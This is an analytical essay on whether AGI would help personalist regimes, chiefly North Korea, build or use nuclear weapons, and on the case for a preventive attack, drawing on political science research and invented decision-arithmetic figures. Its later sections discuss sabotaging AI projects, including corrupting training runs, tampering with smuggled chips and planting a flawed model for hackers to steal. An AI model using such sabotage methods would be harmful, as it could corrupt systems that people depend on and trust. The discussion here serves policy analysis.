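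Way and Weeks start from a dictator's fear of his own army. A ruler with enemies abroad could train better generals, but good generals can also organise a coup. Saddam Hussein worried about this so much that he limited communication even between senior Iraqi officers. A nuclear programme gives the ruler military power through scientists, who are much less likely to overthrow him. Nobody can make him spend the money on something else. North Korea spent about 26 per cent of its GDP on defence in 2019, the highest share of 170 countries, according to US government figures cited by the Carnegie Endowment.

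Iraq's Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi both ended their nuclear programmes and were later overthrown and killed, which has probably given other authoritarian leaders a stronger motive to seek nuclear weapons. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* suggests that such leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions.

In a 2012 draft of their article, Way and Weeks tested the idea on data for 1946 to 2009, with one observation for each country in each year. For the years up to 1999, they scored regimes on eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. For later years, they used another researcher's classification. Way and Weeks ran every test with two lists of dates because scholars disagree about when some nuclear programmes began.

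| Comparison | Personalist regimes | All other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years spent pursuing nuclear weapons | 5.4 or 7 per cent | 2.7 or 2.1 per cent |
| Odds of pursuing them in a given year, after controls | About 5 or 6 times as high | 1 |
| Risk of starting a programme in a given year, in one model | About 2.5 times as high | 1 |

The controls included the number of neighbouring countries, as a rough measure of how dangerous a state's surroundings are. Way and Weeks did not control for past conflicts in their main tests, because other research had found that personalist regimes get into more conflicts, and controlling for something that personal rule helps to cause would distort the estimate of its effect. When they did add measures of conflict and rivalry, the result hardly changed. It also held when they excluded North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

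The 2.5-fold figure is the best guide to what rulers want, because the other comparisons count every year of pursuit and so give more weight to regimes that try for decades and fail. Libya alone contributed more than 30 years. But the 2.5-fold figure depends on only 15 to 17 programme starts. If personal rule made no difference, chance would still produce results this strong between 2 and 9 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the test. Most personalist rulers also never try to get nuclear weapons.

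Sagan (2018), a political scientist at Stanford, points out that only autocracies have started or continued secret weapons programmes after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He lists eight, including South Korea and Taiwan, which were dictatorships at the time. But he counts five democracies among the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons. Accountability seems to have more effect on whether a government cheats on the treaty than on whether it wants nuclear weapons.

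### Building it

A ruler who faces no opposition may still struggle to finish a large secret project. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) blames bad management for most of the slowdown in nuclear programmes since 1970. Nuclear scientists need to cooperate, admit mistakes and make their own technical decisions, and he argues that rulers who depend on fear and favours make this very difficult. China built a bomb despite a famine, while Iraq and Libya spent oil money for decades and failed. Even Stalin gave his physicists a good deal of independence.

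Hymans's main example is Iraq. Before 1981 Saddam put his leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, later took over the programme, and in 1987 he asked the head of one team, Mahdi Obeidi, how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and the machine broke on its first test. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

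Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, studied the same Iraqi programme and blames neglect more than interference. She argues that both rulers had weakened their states to protect themselves from rivals, which left nobody able to plan a complicated project or check its progress. In 1985 Iraqi scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they were clearly going to miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. In Libya, scientists often didn't turn up for work, and the regime could not simply fire them because it had too few scientists.

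Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer thinks that it was starting to make progress after a reorganisation, and that Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If she is right, mismanagement can delay a bomb by many years without preventing it.

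North Korea is a harder case for both Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer. Hymans thought it the ideal example of a regime that would ruin its own programme, and in 2012 he expected progress at a "snail's pace". In 2017 North Korea tested a weapon with a yield well above 100 kilotons. Miller and Narang (2018), in *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*, reply that the two weak early tests were failures only if North Korea learned nothing from them. Braut-Hegghammer excludes North Korea from her theory because she considers it a strong state. Miller and Narang doubt this, since a strong state should have been able to prevent the famine of the 1990s.

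Their own explanation gives more weight to North Korea's circumstances. The Soviet Union and then China protected it from outside pressure. Its engineers developed much of the technology at home, which probably made them better at solving problems than Iraqi or Libyan engineers who depended on imports. Other governments also noticed the programme late. Sagan adds that the regime gave its scientists extensive support. If so, Hymans may be right about how to manage scientists but wrong about how the Kims treated theirs.

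A simple calculation combines the evidence on wanting and building:

relative chance of getting a bomb = relative chance of starting × relative chance of succeeding

Suppose personalist regimes are 2.5 times as likely as other regimes to start a nuclear programme but, to use an invented figure, half as likely to finish one. They would then get the bomb 1.25 times as often. If AGI made them as likely to finish as other regimes, they would get it 2.5 times as often.

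### Would AGI replace the scientists?

No published study has tested whether AGI would remove this handicap, so any answer is an inference from how past programmes failed.

There are good reasons to think AGI would help. Obeidi halved his estimate because he was afraid of Kamel, but an AI model has no family or career to protect. Libya hired Egyptian scientists, some of whom went on strike when the two countries fought in 1977. Copies of a model would not strike, defect or join a coup. If rulers turn to nuclear weapons partly because scientists threaten them less than soldiers do, as Way and Weeks argue, AI scientists should appeal to them even more. A ruler could also have the AI compare his officials' reports with purchase records and test results, which might have shown Saddam by 1987 that his scientists would miss their deadline.

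Even with AGI, the ruler would still set the deadlines and decide whom to believe. If he punishes people for bad news, he may also ignore bad news from a machine, or keep asking until he gets an answer he likes. Sagan reports that Saddam told his intelligence agencies not to write about the United States because intelligence was his own "specialty". The AI would also depend on frightened people for its information. If a technician hides a failed test to avoid prison, the AI's next calculation may be wrong even if it is very good at physics.

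A dictator would also have reason to mistrust the AI. A model stolen from an American company or downloaded from a Chinese one might contain hidden sabotage, and only a few specialists in his country could check for it. Those specialists would then control a system he depended on, and personalist rulers try not to give anyone that kind of power. He might restrict access so tightly that the engineers could hardly use the model. Some regimes might never even install the AI chips they import. When inspectors reached Libya's nuclear sites in 2003, they found imported centrifuges still in their packing crates.

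AGI would probably make the biggest difference in a country like Iraq in the 1980s, which had equipment and trained people but managed them badly. Libya managed its programme even worse, but it would have been less able to use AGI's help. North Korea has already largely overcome this problem, so AGI could speed up its research but would not be saving a failing programme.

### Would such a ruler use the weapons?

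In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument for expecting restraint. He argued that nuclear weapons make every government more careful, because anyone can see that a nuclear war could destroy their country. Leaders need only care about the consequences, even if they are not kind or especially rational, and Waltz wrote that "rulers want to have a country that they can continue to rule". His examples were two dictators whom many people considered irrational. Idi Amin of Uganda stopped provoking Britain once it looked as if Britain might send troops, and Gaddafi of Libya accepted mediation after fighting with Egypt in 1977.

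Waltz also thought nuclear weapons were poor tools for blackmail, since a state that carried out the threat would risk its own destruction. He made exceptions for a country that alone has the bomb or has already suffered heavy losses in a war. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he wrote in a later edition that a nuclear-armed Iraq would be more cautious than one without the bomb.

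Sagan replied in *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter in their joint book. He accepted that leaders may intend to act rationally, but argued that they depend on large organisations with their own habits and interests. Stable deterrence requires that nobody starts a preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal, that each side's forces can survive an attack, and that no weapon goes off by accident or without permission. Sagan thought military organisations might fail to meet each of these conditions. For example, officers tend to prefer fighting now to fighting a stronger enemy later, and rulers who fear coups promote loyal officers over capable ones. He took much of his evidence from the United States, where professional officers serve under strong civilian control, and reasoned that the problems he found there were likely to be worse elsewhere.

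Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz has to be right every time. The arithmetic supports this. If p is the chance of nuclear use in any one year, then:

chance of at least one use in n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A ruler who is sensible nearly all the time can still be too dangerous, because a risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years. Waltz would say that the yearly risk is far smaller.

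In his 2018 article, Sagan applied the argument to personalist dictators. Saddam invaded Iran in 1980 without consulting his advisers, and Kuwait in 1990 after consulting only his son-in-law. Five years after Waltz praised Gaddafi's restraint, Libyan agents bombed a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, and the United States responded by bombing Gaddafi's compound. These cases show that dictators misjudge how others will respond. But neither man had nuclear weapons or much reason to expect nuclear retaliation, so the cases do not refute Waltz's claim that the bomb makes rulers careful.

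Few personalist rulers have had nuclear weapons. Sagan counts only Stalin before Kim, but Way and Weeks also class Mao as a personalist ruler. Stalin had the bomb from 1949 to 1953, Mao from 1964 to 1976, and the Kims have had it since 2006, about 36 years in all. None of them has used it in war. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n years, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is about 8 per cent, so 36 years without use are too few to show that such rulers are safe.

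CISAC's *The World's Most Dangerous Man*, which summarizes a 2022 essay by Sagan, adds Vladimir Putin to the list of personalist rulers. Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert three days into the invasion of Ukraine but has not used nuclear weapons in the war. The alert fits Sagan's view that such rulers make dangerous threats, while the lack of nuclear use fits Waltz's view that they are unlikely to use the weapons.

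### North Korea's launch rules

A ruler who wants above all to survive has a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, but he loses that reason if he expects to die anyway. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 covers this situation. It puts nuclear forces under Kim's sole command and requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, following a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers their command system. The law also allows North Korea to use nuclear weapons first, for example if it judges that an attack on its leadership is imminent.

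Outsiders do not know what "automatic" means in practice. Officers might have sealed orders, or a technical system might send the command. Announcing the rule makes sense as deterrence, because an enemy that believes the threat has less to gain from killing Kim. But the rule also makes mistakes more dangerous. If a communications failure during a crisis looked like an attack on the leadership, officers might launch when nobody had attacked.

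According to *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026), North Korea revised its constitution in 2026 to set out procedures for nuclear command and control and to call itself a "responsible nuclear weapons state". Han thinks the arsenal was once a means of protecting the regime but is now meant for coercion and fighting a war, and he points to exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean ports and airbases. US intelligence agencies still see the weapons mainly as insurance for the regime. The exercises fit that view too, since a country that expects to lose a conventional war has reason to practise using nuclear weapons early. Outsiders can learn about Kim's intentions from the constitution, but it does little to restrain him, because nobody in North Korea can enforce it against him.

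Kim's need for personal control also conflicts with his plans for battlefield weapons. Kelly (2026), in *Who Will Control North Korean Nuclear Weapons in a Conflict?*, argues that Kim would have to let commanders decide when to fire them, and that he is very unlikely to want to share that power. His reluctance should make an unauthorised launch less likely in peacetime. In war, he would have to either let commanders fire without asking him or accept that they cannot fire if they lose contact with him.

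In 2017 the analysts Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda suggested that North Korea had probably chosen a "fail deadly" system, which errs on the side of launching. War on the Rocks (2017) notes that their idea relies on a comparison with Pakistan, which faces a stronger, nuclear-armed India and may let officers decide on nuclear use in wartime. If the comparison is right, it weakens the case that personal rule explains North Korea's choice. Pakistan's officers share at least some power with an elected government, so facing a stronger enemy would be enough to explain such a system.

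### What accountability adds

Accountable governments have done many of the things people fear from dictators. The United States is the only country that has used nuclear weapons in war, and it did so when nobody could retaliate in kind. Waltz thinks American nuclear threats may have helped get Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 and end the Korean War in 1953. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons Iraq turned out not to have, and the United States and Israel have since attacked Iran. In 2017 President Trump threatened to "totally destroy North Korea".

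An American president also needs no one's consent to order a nuclear launch. Voters and courts can punish a leader afterwards, and a parliament can refuse to pay for a ten-year weapons programme, but none of them can do much in the few minutes after a missile warning. Accountability should therefore affect slow decisions, such as whether to build a bomb or start a war, more than quick ones made in a crisis. This fits the evidence that accountability matters, which is stronger for the pursuit of nuclear weapons than for their use.

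Hostility and military weakness explain much of the remaining danger. Anderson and Press (2025) argue that North Korea's growing conventional weakness makes South Korea more tempted to strike first and makes nuclear escalation more likely if war breaks out. Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes the problem as "use it or lose it". The leader of a state with a small arsenal may feel that he has to fire before an enemy destroys his missiles, and "the more rational he is, the itchier his trigger finger could be". A democracy with few missiles and a much stronger enemy would feel the same pressure.

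Personal rule probably increases the danger most by giving the leader bad information. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents that a missile was on its way. US sensors showed nothing, officers quickly reported the error, and nobody in Washington panicked. Sagan asks what would have happened if the false alarm had been in Pyongyang. Because North Korea is poor, its warning system uses old Soviet radar technology with no satellites to check it. Weak accountability adds to this problem, because an officer who admits a serious mistake may be executed. Kim had his uncle executed in 2013, so his advisers know what can happen to people he turns against.

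AGI could raise or lower these risks. Better warning software might catch a false alarm, if somebody dared to pass on the result. Waltz's argument implies that Kim would have less reason to fire early if AGI helped North Korea build missiles that could survive an attack. But Kim might also feel safer making threats. Cohen (2017) expected North Korea to make more dangerous threats once it could hit the United States, though he found that such threats by new nuclear powers tend to cause crises without winning concessions. He thought much would depend on whether Kim feared imminent war and believed he could affect whether it happened. Roehrig and Logan (2024) judge that deterrence against North Korea is stronger than some people fear.

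The riskiest time might be the years before Kim had a force that could survive an attack. His rivals would see him building it and might want to stop him, and Kim would know they had a reason to attack soon.

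## The case for preventive attack

If a government in Washington or Seoul accepts the first four premises and expects AGI to make North Korea much more dangerous within a few years, it could try to deter Kim Jong Un, negotiate with him, build better defences or attack before the danger arrives. Political scientists have a detailed theory of why a government in that position might choose war, but they developed it to explain wars between states whose power grew at different rates. It fits a small country with a copied AI model less well.

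### Prevention, pre-emption and the law

A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems imminent, while a preventive attack responds to a danger that may be years away. The political scientist James Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, and no sheriff is there to stop them. Two states are in the same position if the improvement in a state's chance of winning from striking first outweighs both sides' combined losses from war.

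Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to make war unavoidable. He finds no sign that European leaders thought it was in July 1914, even though they had extreme views about its value. He considers preventive motives more common and more important, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

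Politicians often blur the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attack. A RAND study recounts that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, American leaders promised to take opportunities to strike potential adversaries before they attacked. They called this pre-emption, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq was preventive by the usual definition, since nobody had evidence that Iraq was about to attack.

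The distinction matters in law. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council can also authorise force. Read literally, Article 51 does not allow even a pre-emptive strike, but many lawyers accept one under an older rule, the Caroline test. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. In the dispute that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be proportionate.

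An attack on North Korea because AGI might improve its missiles would fail the Caroline test, because the attacker would have years to deliberate and several other means to choose from. The Security Council could still authorise the attack, but China and Russia would almost certainly veto it.

Supporters of a looser rule reply that Webster was writing in the age of steamships. A nuclear missile can arrive within minutes, so a government that waits until an attack is imminent may have waited too long. They would allow a strike at the last point when it could still prevent the attack. But Kim could use the same rule. If he expected American AGI to find all his launchers within two years, he could say that now was his last chance to strike.

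Governments have launched preventive attacks without the UN Security Council's approval before, so illegality alone would not prevent one. But it would make allies less willing to help, and the United States would need South Korean and Japanese bases for any long campaign.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon explains why governments sometimes fail to reach one even when they agree about who is stronger. One reason he gives is the commitment problem, which is that nobody can hold a rising state to the terms it offers today.

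A simplified calculation shows when this could lead to war. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and p₂ its chance later. The war would cost the rising state a and the declining state b, both measured as shares of whatever they are disputing. By fighting now, the declining state can expect 1 − p₁ − b. If it waits, the best deal it can hope for leaves the rising state with only what that state could get by fighting, which is p₂ − a. The declining state keeps the rest, 1 − p₂ + a. Fighting now is therefore better than even the best later deal if:

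p₂ − p₁ > a + b

War becomes tempting to a declining state when the expected shift in power exceeds the combined costs of fighting. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will go from 20 to 60 per cent, and a war would cost each side 10 per cent of the value of what they are disputing. The declining state can expect 70 per cent of that value by fighting now and at most 50 per cent by waiting. If the war would cost each side 30 per cent, the declining state can expect 50 per cent by fighting now and might get 70 per cent by waiting.

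Fearon's own model has many rounds of bargaining instead of two, and the rising state makes all the demands. There the declining state attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here δ is the weight governments give to the next round compared with the present one, and c is the damage the war does to the declining state, measured in rounds' worth of the disputed benefits. With the same chances of winning, a δ of 0.9 and a c of 2, the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.02. Fighting now is worth 6 rounds of benefits to the declining state, while giving in is worth only 2.8 even if the rising state concedes everything in the first round.

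In this model, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears invasion. Fearon adds that it would have no reason to attack now if it could commit itself to fight later rather than give in to new demands. A firm alliance promise provides that commitment, so the model also supports deterrence.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain pre-emptive attacks and fights over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights. Slower shifts are less dangerous because the two sides can adjust the terms as they go. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), volunteers played a bargaining game in which one side grew stronger between rounds, and they fought fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller. The experiment is weak evidence about how presidents would act because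 no lives were at stake, but it suggests that people respond to the incentive the theory describes.

The theory calls for a large, rapid shift in relative power. AGI seems able to produce one, but it might not favor North Korea, because the United States and South Korea would probably have AGI first, with far more chips to run it on. North Korea's weapons could improve while its chance of winning a war fell. The damage it could do while losing might still rise, especially if it gained a force that could survive an attack. That would improve Kim's bargaining position, but less than a change in who would win.

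Levy notes in *Preventive War* that a limited shift in power is most likely to trigger an attack if it moves a state across an important military threshold, and that acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. North Korea crossed that threshold in 2006. A preventive attack is more tempting and less dangerous against a state that has not yet crossed it, such as Iran.

The theory also assumes that the rising state will use its strength to demand more. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. Better weapons might lead Kim to demand much more if he wants to control South Korea, but they might not if US intelligence agencies are right that he mainly wants to protect his regime.

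An outside power can reduce a commitment problem by penalizing whichever side breaks its promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes this point about rival AI powers, arguing that agreements between them cannot rest on trust alone. China is the obvious candidate for this role with North Korea, since it accounts for most of the country's trade.

Secrecy makes preventive attack more likely. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) shows that if everyone could see a state's decision to build up its weapons, the threat of preventive war would deter the buildup and peace would hold. When a state can hide the decision, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive proof. A few racks of chips running a copied model are easier to hide than an enrichment plant, so AGI would make an attack based on false evidence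 more likely.

### A test for one decision

The commitment problem explains why a government might be tempted, but whether it should attack is a different matter. One way to judge is to compare expected deaths. Without an attack, the expected toll is the chance of the feared harm times its size, or q·D. An attack removes a share s of that risk, but kills people itself and may provoke nuclear retaliation. The expected toll is then C + r·L + q·(1 − s)·D. The attack saves lives on average only if:

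q·s·D > C + r·L

All the values below are invented, and serve only to show how the test works.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the feared harm occurs if nobody attacks | 0.1 |
| s | Share of that risk the attack removes | 0.5 |
| D | Deaths if the harm occurs | 10 million |
| C | Deaths in the war, apart from nuclear retaliation | 0.1 million |
| r | Chance that the attack provokes nuclear retaliation | 0.3 |
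| L | Deaths from that retaliation | 2 million |

The left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 million, or 0.5 million. The right side is 0.1 million + 0.3 × 2 million, or 0.7 million. The attack would cause about 200,000 more deaths than it prevented, so it fails the test.

If the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, r would be zero, the right side would fall to 0.1 million, and the same attack would pass easily. With these figures, it passes whenever the chance of retaliation is below 20 per cent. The argument for preventive attack is therefore strongest before a state has its first bomb, and much weaker for North Korea now than in 1994.

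The result also depends heavily on q and s, the two values that AGI makes hardest to estimate. The next table shows the expected number of lives saved, in millions, as q and s vary and everything else stays the same. The attack passes only where this number is above 0.7.

| Chance of the harm (q) | Attack removes 20% of the risk | Attack removes 50% | Attack removes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
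| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Reasonable people could disagree this much about q because it depends on every premise in the chain. If each of the first four has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and the ruler then has a 40 per cent chance of using the weapons, q is about 0.1. If each of those four has a 50 per cent chance, q is 0.025 and the attack saves about 0.125 million lives. At 90 per cent, q is 0.26 and the attack saves 1.3 million. A modest difference of opinion about each premise is therefore enough to reverse the decision.

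An attack aimed at AI faces a further limit on s, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons and some of the risk would exist without AGI. Suppose the chance of the harm is 0.06 without AGI and 0.1 with it. Even an attack that destroyed every AI chip in the country could remove only the extra 0.04, or 40 per cent of the risk. It would save at most 0.4 million lives and would still fail the test.

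The test compares an attack with doing nothing, but governments have other options. If better security at AI companies and stronger deterrence could remove 30 per cent of the risk without killing anyone, only the extra 20 per cent that an attack would remove should count in its favour. The attack's benefit would then fall from 0.5 million lives to 0.2 million, and its net benefit, even without nuclear retaliation, from 0.4 million to 0.1 million.

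A government can also wait. In a year it may learn whether the target has AGI at all, and it can still attack afterwards. But if the target uses the year to build missiles that can survive an attack, r and L will both rise. The value of waiting depends on whether the attacker's knowledge grows faster than the target's arsenal.

The values also affect one another. A bigger attack might remove more of the risk, but it would look more like an attempt to overthrow the regime, which would make nuclear retaliation more likely. An attack might even increase the long-term danger if survivors rebuilt in secret, or if other governments concluded that only nuclear weapons could protect them. In that case s could be negative, and no value of D would justify the attack.

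The test also doesn't account for who dies. Most of the dead in a Korean war would be Koreans, while people in Washington, who would be in much less danger, might make the decision. The deaths in C would also be nearly certain and come soon, whereas those in D might never happen. A government that adds all these deaths together is making a moral choice that arithmetic can't settle.

### Weapons sites, data centres and sabotage

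Writers on AI and preventive attack often do not say what the attacker would hit. Attacking weapons sites would do the most to slow a nuclear programme, because enrichment plants and missile factories take years to replace. However, such an attack could be justified without AGI. If bombing North Korea's enrichment plants is a bad idea today, the prospect of AGI strengthens the case only to the extent that it makes the future arsenal more dangerous. Bombing the plants would also leave the existing warheads intact. Trying to destroy those too would threaten North Korea's nuclear command system, and a 2022 North Korean law requires an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers that system.

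An attacker could limit its strikes to data centres, which are already military targets in practice. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But a state that runs a copied model does not need a large training site. Its few hundred chips could fit inside an ordinary building or a tunnel, and it could divide them among several sites. Bombing the chips would reduce the number of copies running but would not destroy the model if somebody had kept the weights on a hard drive elsewhere. The attacker would have to keep finding and destroying replacement chips, perhaps for years.

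North Korean scientists might also use a model running on servers in China. An attack on those servers would be an attack on China, which no sensible government would risk to slow North Korean missile research. A government considering an attack would instead have to persuade the Chinese government to cut off access.

Sabotage is less likely to start a war, because it can be secret and need not kill anyone. But most of the proposed methods, such as corrupting a training run, target a project that is training a new model, not a state that already has finished weights. Against such a state, saboteurs would do better to tamper with smuggled chips, or to plant a flawed model where North Korean hackers would steal it. Kim might use the AI less if he even suspected tampering. But a saboteur might break into systems that also serve nuclear forces, and Kim could mistake the intrusion for the start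 of a war.

### What leaders would have to believe

The most systematic study of preventive war over AGI comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude from three scenarios that the probability of such a war is low in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

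Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, lists the four variables in the RAND framework: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to the framework, an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state to get AGI to keep its lead. Leaders who thought they could escape destruction without setting off a general war "might roll the iron dice".

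Experts want to tell political leaders how powerful AGI could be, but Clark points out that leaders who believe them have more reason to attack. A RAND exercise gives this some support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants who thought AGI would give the first country to get it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the US government's usual procedures. The exercise only shows what people recommend in a simulation, where nobody has to live with the results. Bypassing those procedures would still be worrying, because they give officials a chance to question weak intelligence.

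For North Korea, most of the four variables weigh against an attack. The country would be a latecomer with few chips, so the shift in power would be smaller than the one between the United States and China. An attack would work poorly against copied weights and could provoke nuclear retaliation. Only the fourth variable clearly favors an attack, since American and South Korean leaders might well think that a conflict with Kim is inevitable. An attack also could not preserve a monopoly if North Korea had downloaded its AGI, because everyone else could have it too.

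The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks even the first country to get AGI would gain less than many people expect. Intelligence cannot remove chance from war. Germany's plan to conquer France in 1940 was brilliant, but if the Allies had understood it sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. The enemy would also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have adapted to drones. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a state's most important interests.

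If Weisiger is right and leaders agree with him, they have little reason to start a preventive war. But his argument is mostly about battles between advanced militaries. It is less reassuring about a state that uses AGI to make a small nuclear force more reliable, because such a force can threaten a city without winning battles.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why American or Chinese leaders might hold back from a preventive attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think leaders might do so again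 rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Only some of these reasons would apply to North Korea. Its nuclear weapons would still deter an attack, and running a computer model would still look harmless to most of the world. But by the time North Korea had AGI, American leaders would have been using it for a year or more, so they would be unlikely to dismiss it as science fiction. They might also be more willing to threaten a poor country with perhaps 60 warheads than to threaten China. However, a copied model running on a few hundred chips is unlikely to produce the sudden burst of self-improvement that worries Rendall and colleagues most, because that would take far more computing power.

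### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will make attacks unnecessary. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, perhaps first by secretly degrading its training runs and eventually by destroying its data centres. Because every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from trying.

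Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the plan in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and Mazarr repeats their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no clear point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could also use it to block them.

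Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The threat of mutual destruction kept the peace because each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither could gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side would constantly be ready to attack first while watching the other for ambiguous signs. He would rather both countries made their own systems harder to disable and promised not to attack each other's AI projects. RAND has since proposed a similar approach, AGI Rideout, which relies on the ability to withstand attacks instead of slowing rivals down.

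Supporters of MAIM have answered some of these objections. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* points out that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rival AI projects and prepare cyberattacks. It also argues that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make threatened sabotage self-defence. This would stretch Article 51 a long way, since building a computer system is not an armed attack. The reply also does not resolve the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

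MAIM is a plan for the United States and China, and the arguments for and against it change when the target is a small state. The objection that there would be hundreds of targets doesn't apply to North Korea, which would have only a few. The United States could destroy a building there if it knew which one. But finding the right building would be harder, because a small collection of chips gives off far fewer signs than a giant data centre. The threat of attack would also deter Kim less. He would not be making a visible bid for world dominance, and he could reasonably expect his scientists to benefit from a copied model before his rivals noticed they had it.

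For small states and terrorists, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on non-proliferation rather than MAIM, which means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI abilities from spreading. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the competition between AI powers. When shared dangers such as misuse and proliferation are added to its model, they could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. Such an agreement would do more about chips hidden in North Korea, or servers in China, than an American threat to bomb them.

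### A treaty that allows force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that provides for the use of force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban large training runs, restrict research that could lead to superintelligence, and inspect any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

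Article XII deals with states that refuse to comply, including those that never joined. Members may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or is about to start. These actions range from cyberattacks and seizing chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may not use an attack to take territory or change a government, and they must state publicly what they are attacking and what would make them stop. The coalition's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, reviews every action afterwards.

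Scher and colleagues accept these risks because they believe superintelligence could kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. In the decision test, a D of 8 billion and a q of 0.1 make the expected toll 800 million deaths. An attack that removed even 1 per cent of that risk would save 8 million lives on average, far more than the 0.7 million deaths it was expected to cause in the invented example. An argument for force based on extinction can therefore hold even when s is very low. But it is also open to abuse, because almost any attack passes the test if the attacker claims that everyone might otherwise die.

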